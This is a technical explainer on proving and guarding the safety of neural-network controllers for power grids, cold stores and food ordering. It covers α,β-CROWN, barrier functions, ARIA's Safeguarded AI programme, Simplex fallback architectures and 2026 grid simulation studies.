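Splitting by hand soon becomes impossible because every ReLU that could be on or off doubles the number of cases. With 150 undecided ReLUs, there are 2¹⁵⁰ cases, or about 10⁴⁵. Both main methods try to answer the question without checking most of them.

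Mixed-integer encoding describes the network exactly and hands it to an optimisation program. Take a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output a obeys four inequalities, in which b is a switch that can only be 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u · b, a ≤ z − l · (1 − b)

When b is 0, the first and third inequalities force a to be 0. When b is 1, the second and fourth make a equal to z. The program then looks for the input that breaks the limit by the largest amount, and discards groups of switch settings once it can show that none of them gives a larger violation than the worst found so far. If it finishes, it returns the exact size of the largest violation and the input that causes it.

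Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and carries the lines through the network, which yields a straight-line bound on the output. In the example, the line 0.5x lies above ReLU(x − 0.5) everywhere from 0 to 1. Any line α(x − 0.5) lies below it, for a slope α between 0 and 1. Since ReLU(x) is simply x here,

0.5x ≤ y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5)

If α is 0, the upper bound is 1, which is too high to prove the limit of 0.8. Raising α to 0.5 lowers the bound to 0.75, which is enough, and setting it to 1 gives the exact answer, 0.5, without any splitting. A good choice of slopes can therefore replace a lot of splitting.

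The program α,β-CROWN automates this and has dominated recent competitions in neural network verification. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe its usual steps. It first searches for an input that breaks the limit, since one counterexample is enough to disprove the claim. If it finds none, it computes bounds once for the whole region. If those are too loose, it splits the region into smaller pieces, where straight lines fit better, and repeats. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at a time. The result is "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown". An unknown result cannot support an assurance case, though it is not evidence of danger.

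### What proofs have shown about power dispatch

Grid researchers have mostly applied these methods to optimal power flow, the calculation behind dispatch. A neural network trained on solved examples can approximate the solution far faster than a conventional program can calculate it. But the network's answers may violate the grid limits that the conventional program enforces, because the network was only trained on examples that respect those limits.

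The early studies used DC power flow, a linear approximation that treats voltages as constant. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) trained networks with three layers of 50 ReLUs for grids of 9 to 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. They sampled 100,000 demand patterns for each grid, with each load between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The networks did well on the usual measure, average error, which was below 1% of the generators' ranges.

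The exact worst violations, computed with a mixed-integer encoding, were on average 6.7 times larger than the worst among all 100,000 samples. On the 118-bus grid, the largest line overload in the samples was 15.6 MW, while the true worst case was 510.8 MW, 32.7 times larger and about 12% of the grid's maximum load. For the 57-bus grid, the same method proved that no demand pattern in the region would overload any line.

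Random sampling misses these cases because they lie at the edges of the region. The 118-bus grid has 99 loads. If a dangerous pattern needs every load to be in the top or bottom tenth of its range, a random sample hits it with probability 0.2⁹⁹, or about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Venzke and colleagues found a partial remedy, which is to train the network on a wider range of demand than it will receive in use. On three of the grids, trimming each end of the demand range by 8% of maximum load cut every guaranteed worst case to below a fifth of its original value.

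Real loads tend to rise and fall together, so an extreme pattern with half the towns at their peak and their neighbours at their minimum may be physically possible but unrealistic. This is a fair criticism of the size of the numbers, but it doesn't justify relying on the sampling figure. Nobody knows how much of the gap consists of unrealistic patterns until someone rules them out explicitly, for instance by limiting how far neighbouring loads can differ.

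Exact encoding becomes slow as networks grow. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, trained a network with ten layers and 1,000 ReLUs on a 300-bus grid and let every load vary by 25% either way. To check all 68 generator limits at once, they needed the smallest of 68 safety margins. The smaller of two numbers p and q is p − ReLU(p − q), so a few extra layers can compute the smallest margin inside the network. The two-ReLU network above uses the same trick to output the smaller of x and 0.5.

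With the generators' real limits, α,β-CROWN found a violation in under six seconds. It could prove the network safe only after the researchers raised the limits by 20%. That proof took 18 seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi, working on the exact encoding, had not finished after an hour. The proof does not show that the network is safe in practice, because operators cannot raise a generator's capacity by 20%. The network would need to be retrained with a margin or given a final step that caps excessive set points.

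Chevalier and colleagues also tried to prove compliance with the N-1 rule, which covers the loss of any one component. This limit matters most to grid operators and is among the hardest to prove. Even for a neural network with four ReLUs on a test grid of four buses and four lines, a first pass of their faster method settled only two of six cases, although the exact method showed that all six were safe.

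### Training networks that are easier to prove safe

Real grids also have voltage limits, which DC power flow ignores. The full AC equations multiply voltages by currents, which makes exact encoding impractical for all but small cases. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, therefore built the proof into the training. At each round, their program quickly computes a bound on the worst violation over the whole region and adds it to the score that training minimises, whereas ordinary training penalises only the violations in the samples.

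They used grids of 57 to 793 buses and networks with three layers of 75 to 250 ReLUs. After training, they used binary search to bound the worst violation, running the full α,β-CROWN to check whether the violation was below each value tried. The table shows how far voltage could lie outside its permitted range, as a multiple of nominal voltage, for networks that predict the voltage at every bus.

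| Grid | Ordinary training, worst in 5,000 tests | Ordinary training, guaranteed bound | Training with bounds, worst in 5,000 tests | Training with bounds, guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

These are upper bounds, unlike the exact worst cases of 2020. The true worst violation lies between the test result and the bound, and the search stopped after at most 300 seconds. The bound of 53 times nominal voltage outside the permitted range mostly reflects loose bounds on a network that nobody had trained to make proofs easier. The bound of 0.35 is far more informative but still too large, because it allows voltage to fall outside the limits by 35% of nominal, and European customers are normally entitled to voltage within 10%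 of nominal.

Giraud and colleagues write that they verified all the operating limits, meaning that each limit now has a guaranteed figure for its worst-case violation. Most of these figures are above zero. The worst-case line overload fell to zero on the 57-bus grid, but not on the larger ones. Some generator set points could still exceed their limits by a wide margin, which the researchers consider manageable because software can clamp a set point to its permitted range. But if a generator is held to 300 MW when the plan called for 350 MW, another source has to supply the missing 50 MW.

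Getting the better guarantees also lengthened training for the largest grid from 20 hours to 28. The match between supply and demand at individual buses, already poor, fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for real power, though the total for the grid stayed within about 1.3%. A different design in the same study predicts only the generators' set points and leaves the rest to a conventional power-flow program. This design always balances supply and demand, but α,β-CROWN can't trace bounds through that program, so most voltages and all line flows go unproved.

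Even so, retraining undermines both proofs and operating experience, and proofs have the large advantage that a computer can attempt a new one almost immediately. Venzke and colleagues needed about five minutes per network on a laptop. A company could require a successful proof before every software update.

### From single decisions to closed loops

A dispatch network gives one answer for each demand pattern, and the proofs above treat each answer separately. They don't show whether a generator can move from one set point to the next in time, which Giraud and colleagues leave to future work. A controller in a loop changes the state it measures next, so a small error can grow from step to step even if every command stays within limits.

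A Lyapunov function deals with this by giving each state a number V that measures, roughly, how far the system is from where it should be. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. The loop is stable if every step reduces V by at least a fixed fraction κ:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(present state)

Suppose a cold store's temperature is off by e degrees, and each control step leaves 80% of the error. With V = e², the next value is 0.64e², so the condition holds with κ = 0.36, and the error shrinks toward zero. A controller that reacts too strongly might turn an error of e into −1.2e. V then grows by 44% a step, and the temperature swings more widely each time. With a learned controller, the factor multiplying the error differs from state to state, so the condition must be checked in every state. Since the controller, the model of the store and V are all formulas, a computer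 can combine them into one formula and bound its output as it would bound a neural network's.

Even if the inequality holds everywhere in the region that the computer checked, the system may drift out of that region. Li and colleagues solve this by choosing a threshold ρ and checking that, from every state in the region where V is below ρ, the next step shrinks V sufficiently and stays inside the region. A system that starts in the region with V below ρ can then never leave, because V only falls and the same check covers every later step. Very close to the target, V is almost zero, and even slight looseness in the bounds makes the proof fail. For systems that change continuously, they therefore leave out a small zone around the target and prove that the system enters the zone and stays there.

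Stability doesn't guarantee safety, since a store could pass through 8 °C on its way back to 3 °C. A barrier function addresses that directly. It is a function h that is zero or positive in the safe states and negative outside them, and the condition limits how fast it may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −c · h, for some positive constant c

As the system nears the edge of the safe set, h and its permitted rate of decrease both approach zero. At the edge, h cannot fall at all, so the system can't cross. A safety filter can also use such a function while the plant is running to block any command that would break the condition.

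A proof can fail for a safe controller if h is poorly chosen. In the refrigerated warehouse, a one-hour power cut warms the food by 0.3 °C, and the limit is 5 °C. The obvious choice is h = 5 − T, where T is the temperature of the warmest pallet. With c at 1 per hour, the condition allows warming at 0.3 °C per hour only while T is at most 4.7 °C. A cut that starts at 4.6 °C ends safely at 4.9 °C, but it breaks the condition after 20 minutes, so the proof fails.

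A better choice counts the time left. With s hours of the cut remaining, let

h = 5 − T − 0.3 · s

During a cut, T rises by 0.3 °C per hour while s falls by one hour per hour. These changes cancel, so h stays constant and the condition holds throughout. At the start of the cut, s is 1, so h is zero or more exactly when T is at most 4.7 °C. For the cuts, we therefore only need to prove that the network never starts one when T is above 4.7 °C. This is a question about a single output, which the earlier methods can answer. The proof also requires that, between cuts, the cooling stops any rise in T before it reaches 5 °C.

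For complicated systems, nobody can write down V or h by inspection, so researchers often train another neural network to represent the function. The function can come from any source, as long as the verifier confirms that it meets the conditions. One training method feeds counterexamples back into the training data until the verifier can't find any more. Another trains the network directly on guaranteed bounds, as Giraud and colleagues did for power flow. For a simulated drone moving in two dimensions, Li and colleagues report that the controller trained on bounds took a fifth as long to verify.

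However, their coded examples have only one or two state variables, including a standard two-variable oscillator. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of variables if the verifier has to split a region along every one. With 100 slices per variable, two variables give 10,000 pieces and ten give 10²⁰. Clever splitting avoids most of them, but describing the voltages alone of a 793-bus grid takes 1,586 numbers. A closed-loop proof is a realistic aim for one battery or one building but a long way off for a whole transmission grid.

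### Cold stores, pasteurisers and milk orders

By that measure, many food processes look like easier subjects for proof. A simple model of a cold store has few variables, its temperature changes slowly, and its limit is a single number. The mathematics used for a drone also applies to a cold store. Li and colleagues include no example from food processing or inventory control, so the warehouse proof above illustrates the method but isn't evidence that anyone has used it in a real store.

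A proof is also less useful where a simple guard already prevents the harm. In a pasteuriser, the return valve sends underheated milk back whatever the learned controller does. Proving that the controller always holds 72 °C would reduce wasted milk and energy but add little to food safety. Proofs would be more useful for decisions without a similar guard, such as automatic orders.

In the milk-ordering example from the first section, the shop's stock and outstanding orders must together cover three days of sales. If a learned ordering program always tops them up to at least 150 cartons, the shop can't run out as long as it sells at most 50 cartons a day. A verifier could check whether the program does this for every combination of stock, weekday and weather in a stated range. A second limit could prevent waste. If the total never exceeds 150 cartons, the shop sells at least 25 a day, and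 staff sell the oldest first, every carton is sold within six days of the evening it was ordered.

The weak point of a proof about an ordering program is its assumption about sales, because somebody has to choose the range of demand it covers. Physics limits how fast 20 tonnes of chilled food can warm up, but nothing comparable keeps customers from buying 60 cartons the day before a storm. If the range is narrow, the guarantee fails when it matters most, but the program can satisfy a wide range only by holding stock that will often go to waste.

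### The case for guarantees in infrastructure

David Dalrymple, who led a British research programme on the subject, argues in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025) that critical infrastructure needs proofs because testing has limits that more testing can't overcome. First, tests can miss combinations of events. They might include equipment failures and heatwaves but not a transformer overheating during a heatwave just as clouds cut solar output. Second, fixing one failure can cause another. If engineers forbid a controller to shut down a plant when demand is high, they may also block an emergency shutdown that the plant needs. Third, tests describe past behaviour and can't guarantee how the system will behave in conditions that nobody thought to test.

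This slightly understates what testing can show, since running without failures does put a numerical bound on the failure rate, but only for conditions like those of the test.

In Dalrymple's alternative, experts use AI to help them turn requirements, such as a minimum voltage or a set number of minutes of backup power, into equations. A powerful general AI system then produces a narrow controller for one grid, together with a proof that the controller stays within the limits. A separate program checks the proof before anyone installs the controller, so nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote the proof. Checking a proof is much simpler than finding one, so engineers can keep the checker small enough to review in full. The same reasoning favours a simple guard around a learned controller.

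Guarantees are expected to save money as well as protect the grid. According to Dalrymple, grid operators don't know precisely how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants running even when renewable power is plentiful. Dalrymple puts the annual cost of balancing Britain's grid at over £3 billion. Guarantees could let operators run closer to the real limits, but only if the worst-case bounds are tight. Bounds as loose as those for AC power flow would require even larger reserves.

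### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, backed this idea with £59 million. Its call for proposals in *Safeguarded AI* (2024) set aside £5.4 million for about ten pilot projects in practical settings. Possible uses for power grids included dispatching power in real time, stabilising the grid and updating network models as households install solar panels. Possible uses for supply chains included forecasting demand, planning deliveries to warehouses and routing delivery vans. A second phase of a little over £8 million would then have paid two to four teams to build products. The most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using such a system in daily work by 2028.

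The selection criteria show where ARIA expected proofs to work. Applicants needed a problem that scientists already understood, that wasn't too sensitive to its starting conditions, and that an existing controller already handled in some way, for comparison. Grid dispatch meets all these criteria fairly well, and better than consumer demand for food does.

One of the pilots, SAILS, led by the start-up HASH, applies the approach to supply chains for medicines, which share some problems with food, such as expiry dates. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in those supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of their processes, and identified the most promising uses. ARIA reports no proved controller from the project so far, and the results are mainly about what users need and how to model it.

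ARIA has since dropped the second phase for physical systems. The pilots could run to their planned end, and ARIA was considering extending a few. It also cancelled a separate £18 million plan for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning part. ARIA attributes that cancellation to a strategic pivot. The programme now concentrates on general verification tools and on cybersecurity.

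ARIA gave the speed of AI progress as its reason. It had wanted to show that society could benefit from powerful AI through a restricted channel that released only applications backed by proofs. That plan assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous general-purpose systems off the open market. ARIA concluded that this assumption had turned out to be false and that secure software had become the most urgent need. In 2024, it had taken the opposite position, steering applicants away from verified software because experts already considered it possible and valuable.

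This explanation does not suggest that proofs had failed on grids or in supply chains, but the programme stopped before the phase that would have tested them there. Grid balancing and supply chains remain on ARIA's list of possible demonstrations, so the central claim, that a proved controller can outperform present practice in a working plant, is still open.

### When the model is wrong

The main objection to these proofs is that a proof is only as reliable as its model and specification. The warehouse proof assumed that food warms by 0.3 °C per hour during a cut. If someone leaves a loading door open and the rate rises to 0.5 °C per hour, a one-hour cut that starts at 4.7 °C ends at 5.2 °C instead of the predicted 5.0 °C. The mathematics is still correct, but the proof doesn't apply because its assumption about warming no longer holds.

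Grid proofs have the same weakness. Venzke and colleagues assumed a fixed set of lines, so their guarantees no longer hold when a storm takes one out. The weakness is subtler in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (Su and Zhao, 2024), which studies whether generators stay in step after a fault. Simulating each fault takes seconds or longer, so Su and Zhao trained a network to predict the outcome and used it to plan safe generator outputs on a 500-bus model of South Carolina's grid. They then used α,β-CROWN to check whether the prediction would stay the same if solar output, generation or demand differed somewhat from the forecast.

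The method helped. A plan made without the check looked stable, but when Su and Zhao varied the conditions and ran full simulations, they found two unstable cases among a few hundred. The checked plan cost $19,057.80 instead of $19,035.60, and every full simulation they ran on it was stable. But the proof covers only the network's predictions. The network classifies 99.15% of cases correctly, so about one in 118 is wrong, and proving that a wrong prediction won't change does not show that the plan is stable. The full simulations, which are tests rather than proofs, are therefore an essential part of the evidence.

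Supporters of guarantees have a two-part reply. The first is to use a conservative model, which covers every behaviour the real system might show and some that it never would. The warehouse model could allow any warming rate up to 0.5 °C per hour. The proof would then hold with the door open, but cuts could start only at 4.5 °C or below, and the owner would have less reserve to sell. Li and colleagues give a version of the stability condition that holds for any disturbance up to a stated size. Measurements on the real plant, such as those that keep a digital twin accurate, should determine how large the allowance is.

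The second part is to check the model while the system runs. Dalrymple's proposal includes continuous monitoring to confirm that actual conditions still match the proof's assumptions. In the warehouse, a runtime monitor could compare the measured warming rate with 0.5 °C per hour and restore full cooling if the food warms faster. Together, the two parts reduce the question of whether the model is right to a few assumptions that instruments can check.

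This reply works well for the warehouse, where a probe measures the assumption directly and there are many minutes to act. It is weaker for the grid, where frequency may leave its safe range within seconds of a large loss of generation. The monitor may then detect a broken assumption too late for anything but emergency protection. The fallback controller also has to keep power flowing in conditions that the proof didn't cover. And a monitor doesn't help with a variable that the designers left out of the model, because it doesn't measure that variable.

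Monitoring also does not catch errors in the specification. If the 5 °C limit is too warm for a new kind of salad, people can fall ill even though the controller stays within its proved limit and no monitor raises an alarm. Faulty requirements have caused aviation accidents, which suggests that specification errors will account for more of the remaining risk as proofs improve.

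## Runtime safety filters and fallback controllers

Detecting that a controller has left its assessed limits improves safety only if the plant then moves to a safer state, and the appropriate state depends on the plant. A fail-safe design ends in a harmless state after a failure, while a fail-operational design keeps the service going, perhaps at reduced performance.

Continuous pasteurisers have a fail-safe flow-diversion valve that sends under-heated milk back, but the valve responds only to low temperature. According to the Alabama Administrative Code, how long milk spends in the holding tube depends on the pump's speed and the tube's dimensions. Suppose a dairy sized its tube for exactly 15 seconds, and a learned controller trained to raise output ran the pump 25% faster. The milk would spend only 12 seconds in the tube but still arrive at 72 °C, so the valve would let it through. The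 dairy therefore also needs a cap on pump speed that the learned controller can't change.

A grid's fallback must keep supplying power, and some food processes must also keep running. A freezer with its compressors off is safe for a few hours at most, and a shop's shelves soon empty if its ordering program stops. Dai and colleagues describe a fail-operational fallback for ordering. If delivery times jump, or orders swing much more than sales do, the system returns to a base-stock rule, which orders enough to bring stock plus outstanding orders up to a fixed level, such as the milk shop's 150 cartons. If the warning signs persist, a person has to approve the orders.

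### The Simplex architecture

Engineers often pair an untrusted controller with a trusted fallback in a design called the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. The untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, proposes each action. A monitor checks the proposal, and the fallback controller takes over if the proposal fails the check. *S3A* (2012) describes the principle as using simplicity to control complexity. The fallback can be very simple. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the fallback in one system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground is a fixed roll and pull-up manoeuvre.

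The design depends on recoverable states, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as those from which the fallback can keep the plant within its limits from then on. Not every safe state is recoverable, because physical systems take time to respond. If a freezer's limit is −18 °C and its compressors are off, −18.01 °C is still safe but no longer recoverable, because the food will warm past the limit before the compressors can cool it.

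Suppose the plant starts in a recoverable state. The monitor accepts a proposed action only if that action will leave the plant recoverable. Otherwise the fallback acts, and by definition it keeps the plant recoverable. The next state is recoverable in both cases, so the same reasoning applies to every later step.

This argument does not depend on how the untrusted controller behaves, so it would hold even if that controller proposed random numbers. Engineers therefore need to fully verify only the monitor and the fallback. The argument does depend on accurate sensors, a correct model of the plant, and the monitor and fallback actually running.

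### Shields and barrier-function filters

Handing the whole plant to a fallback controller is a drastic response to a command that is only slightly wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes this from two milder interventions. A shield rejects or replaces an unsafe command, and a safety filter changes the command as little as possible.

Shields suit choices between separate options, such as which power line to disconnect. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, gives the calculation for a grid. At every step, the shield simulates the proposed action and predicts the loading of each line as a fraction of its limit. If any line would exceed its limit, the shield solves this problem:

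minimise the number of controls on which the new action differs from the proposal, subject to: highest predicted line loading ≤ 1

For example, a controller proposes to disconnect lines A and B, and the simulation shows that a third line would then carry 110% of its limit. The shield then simulates disconnecting only A and finds that the most heavily loaded line would carry 96% of its limit. It carries out this action because it differs from the proposal in just one control.

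For quantities that vary smoothly, such as compressor power, a filter can apply the barrier-function condition from the closed-loop proofs while the plant is running. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the standard form. With u as the command and h as the barrier function, the filter solves:

minimise ½ · (u − proposed u)², subject to: rate of change of h ≥ −c · h

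Take a freezer room with a limit of −18 °C, so that h = −18 − T for a temperature T. Without cooling, the room warms by 0.5 °C per hour, and full cooling takes away 2 °C per hour. If u is the fraction of full cooling, h changes at a rate of 2u − 0.5. With c at 1 per hour, the condition becomes

u ≥ (0.5 − h) / 2

At −18.5 °C, h is 0.5 and the filter accepts any command. At −18.2 °C, it requires at least 15% of full cooling, so it replaces a proposal of zero with 15% and leaves a proposal of 40% unchanged. At −18 °C, the minimum is 25%, exactly enough to stop the room from warming.

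### When the fallback must take over

The filter above assumes that cooling responds immediately. If the compressors are off and take time to restart, the monitor has to act earlier. Suppose the refrigerated warehouse has a frozen section with the following assumed figures:

- the food must stay at or below −18 °C
- it warms by 0.5 °C per hour with the cooling off
- the monitor checks the temperature every 15 minutes
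- the compressors need 30 minutes to restart and stop the warming

If the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge after one check, it cannot intervene for another 15 minutes, and cooling then takes 30 minutes to return. The food may warm by 0.375 °C in those 45 minutes, so the fallback must take over at −18.375 °C or colder.

In a worst case, the system needs all of this margin. At 14:00, the monitor reads −18.376 °C and does not intervene. A moment later, the learned controller switches off the cooling. At 14:15, the reading is −18.251 °C and the fallback takes over. The food keeps warming until 14:45, when it peaks at −18.001 °C.

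*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the general technique, which is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long each step lasts. If the probe may also read too cold, its greatest error belongs in the margin:

threshold = limit − warming rate × (time between checks + restart time) − probe error

All the inputs are measurements or assumptions about the plant, and a mistake in any of them breaks the guarantee. If someone leaves a loading door open and the food warms by 0.8 °C per hour, it gains 0.6 °C in those 45 minutes and goes from −18.375 °C to −17.775 °C, even though the monitor and the fallback have worked as designed. The threshold should have been −18.6 °C. A probe that reads 0.5 °C too cold has a similar effect because its error is larger than the original margin.

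A monitor that also checks the warming rate catches some of these cases. At the assumed rate, food warms by at most 0.125 °C between checks. If the door is open and the reading rises from −18.8 °C to −18.6 °C, the fallback takes over at −18.6 °C and the food peaks at −18.2 °C. But if the door opens just after a reading of −18.376 °C, the next check comes too late. The owner therefore has to set the threshold for the fastest warming that the stated operating conditions allow.

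### Grid experiments from 2026

Three studies from 2026 tested learned grid controllers with guards of this kind. All three are simulations.

Malik's April study used Grid2Op, a transmission-grid simulator used to train control programs. A learned policy chose whether to do nothing or disconnect one line, and a shield simulated each choice one step ahead. In the main test, Malik forced a line out of service on a 14-bus grid and ran each controller for up to 200 steps. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

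| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading, as a fraction of the limit | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned policy, no shield | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Ordinary learned policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-layer (hierarchical) policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield helped the ordinary policy survive three times as long, but lines still went 14% over their limits on average at the peak, probably because the shield could only veto actions. The version Malik tested replaced a blocked action with doing nothing, which does not relieve an overload the outage has already caused.

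The two-layer policy did much better, but the shield blocked only one of its actions in every four runs. Most of the improvement over the shielded ordinary policy must therefore have come from the policy itself. Malik did not run the two-layer policy without a shield in this test, so the shield's exact contribution is unknown. A second test used a larger grid that the policies had never seen. Every version lasted all 200 steps, including the ordinary policy without a shield, so the test was too easy to show a survival benefit.

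In July, *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) tested a guard with a better fallback. The test used a 140-bus model of the grid in the north-eastern United States and neighbouring areas, with 48 generators. Shamseldein replaced the 14 largest generators with wind turbines, which cut the inertia constant from about 5.2 to 3.1 seconds. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, learned from 12 hours of simulated operation and proposed new set points for the generators every tenth of a second.

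Each proposal had to pass two checks. The first used a linear approximation to predict the flow on all 233 lines, which took about 2 milliseconds. The second modelled the grid as a single rotating machine, simulated the next second, and rejected the proposal if frequency would fall below 59.4 Hz or change faster than 0.5 Hz per second. If a proposal failed either check, a conventional frequency controller set the outputs instead.

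The guard rejected about 1% of proposals in 22 runs of 40 seconds each. The learned controller cut the accumulated control error by more than 99% compared with the conventional controller alone. But the conventional controller's error was already tiny, equivalent to an average of about 6.5 kW over a run. The simulator also forced supply and demand to balance at every step, which kept frequency near 60 Hz whichever controller was active. Shamseldein acknowledges both points. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether the learned controller would handle a real imbalance better.

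The results are more informative about the guard. When Shamseldein restored the grid's original inertia, the guard rejected 99.9% of proposals, and the conventional controller ran the grid almost alone without breaking a limit. When inertia was cut further, to 2.1 seconds, the guard rejected 11.5%. Shamseldein attributes the 99.9% to the network having specialised in the low-inertia grid, but this is not fully convincing because the training data covered inertia from 3 to 8 seconds. Retraining also changed the rejection rate. A second network, trained separately on the full data, had 14% of its proposals rejected.

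The contingency tests were much weaker for lines than for generators. Shamseldein tried to simulate the loss of each of 20 generators and 20 lines. All the generator simulations worked, but the power-flow program found a solution for only one of the line losses. The guard also cannot detect oscillations between regions, because its second check represents the grid as a single machine.

The September study, Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, switched from a learned controller to an optimisation program when the learned controller faced an unfamiliar situation. The program finds the cheapest action within the modelled network limits for the current hour. The study's larger test system was a European low-voltage network with 907 buses, where the controller managed generators, batteries and voltage equipment hour by hour.

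Zhang measured unfamiliarity by training several networks to predict how well an action would turn out. Their predictions tend to be similar in situations like those in training and to differ elsewhere, so a large difference triggers the switch. To set the threshold, Zhang collected situations in which the learned controller did much worse than a reference controller, then chose the difference that would trigger the switch in 90% of them. The scale of these differences varies between trained models, so every retraining requires a new calibration.

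Zhang then tested unusual conditions new to the controller, including demand from other cities' meters, lost solar output, noisy sensors and deliberately falsified measurements. The program switched to the fallback in 75.8% of these test runs. In the critical cases, this removed 94.0% of the excess limit violations, measured against the reference controller. A looser threshold, meant to catch 80% of the bad situations, reduced use of the fallback to 61.5% of runs and still removed 88.0% of the excess violations.

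Zhang also tested standard methods that measure only how far a situation lies from the training data. These methods recognised unusual conditions almost as well as the disagreement score, but were nearly useless at ranking them by the harm they caused. The disagreement score ranked them moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.46 between the score and excess violations (1 would be perfect).

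Zhang's monitor is a set of learned networks, so engineers can't verify it as the Simplex argument requires. Networks trained on the same data may agree on a wrong answer. Missing one bad situation in ten would also be poor performance for a safety function. If every miss were a dangerous failure, that rate would be at the limit of the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508.

### Shared sensors and shared computers

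If a monitor and the learned controller use the same probe, an error in the probe affects both. *Towards Safe World Models* warns of the same problem in filters that share a planner's camera, map or internal estimates. The remedy is to give the monitor its own sensor, preferably of a different make and in a different place, and to treat disagreement between the two sensors as a fault.

Dairies already do something similar. The FDA, the US food and drug regulator, considers recording thermometers too mechanically complex to be entirely reliable. Its 2023 model milk code therefore requires batch pasteurisers to have a second, simpler thermometer that shows the temperature directly. The operator compares the two at the start of each holding period, and the recorder must not read higher than the simpler thermometer. It may read lower, because such an error only leads to extra heating. A freezer's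 monitor could similarly favour extra cooling by acting on the warmer of two readings.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that a self-driving car can use separate sensors to maintain two independent pictures of its surroundings without false alarms. Comparing two thermometers is much easier. The difficulty for a grid lies in between, since any site can measure frequency for itself, but checking every line flow takes data from hundreds of places. Shamseldein did not test the guard with corrupted data. In Zhang's tests, falsified measurements generally raised the disagreement score, but switching to the fallback helps only if the fallback receives true measurements.

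The monitor and the fallback can also fail together if they run on the same computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if both run correctly in every control cycle, and a crash in the operating system can stop both. One solution, described in *S3A*, is to move them to a separate chip. This also helps against attacks such as Stuxnet, malware that reprogrammed industrial controllers. The monitor in *S3A* watches the state of the computer as well as the plant, so it may detect an intrusion before the plant malfunctions.

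### A fallback that no longer fits the plant

A fallback that rarely runs can become outdated without anyone noticing. For example, the milk shop's base-stock level of 150 cartons is too low once sales have risen to 60 a day, so the shop runs out of milk if the monitor switches back to that rule. A conventional frequency controller can be outdated in the same way if it was tuned for a grid with more inertia.

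The simplest precaution is to use the fallback on purpose, for instance on one quiet day a month, and to review its settings whenever the plant changes. The system in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) checks the safety of the fallback's commands while the plant is running, so the fallback doesn't have to be verified in advance. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

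For the freezer, the monitor could ask the fallback for a plan covering the next few hours before accepting an action, then simulate that plan from the state the action would produce. If the food stays cold enough and the plan ends in a state that the plant can hold, the monitor accepts the action and stores the plan. If not, it carries out the last plan that passed. If the fallback's settings are outdated, its new plan fails the check while the monitor still has a good one stored. However, the simulation needs an accurate model of the freezer, so this method requires trusting the model instead of the fallback.

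Another option is to have several fallback controllers, since no single one suits every condition. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) studies Simplex designs with more than one candidate fallback. A grid operator might keep one frequency controller for windy nights with little inertia and another for days when large steam plants are running.

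### Switching back and forth

If the monitor hands control back as soon as the danger has passed, the learned controller may repeat the same mistake. In the freezer, the fallback would cool the food to just below −18.375 °C and hand back control, the learned controller would switch off the compressors again, and the fallback would soon have to restart them. The food would stay safe, but frequent restarts wear out the compressors. On a grid, generators would receive alternating instructions from two controllers, which could set off oscillations. Shamseldein's guard received ten proposals a second and rejected 0.78% of them, an average of one change of controller about every 13 seconds.

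Engineers prevent this by using different thresholds for switching to the fallback and switching back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows the switch back only when the system is both safe and stable. The FDA's milk code has a similar rule for equipment that concentrates raw milk through membranes. Milk that warms above 21.1 °C must leave the normal flow at once, and if it goes to the balance tank, it stays diverted until it has cooled below 18.3 °C. The freezer's fallback could likewise keep control until the food reaches −20 °C. Limiting how fast the power can change during a handover also helps.

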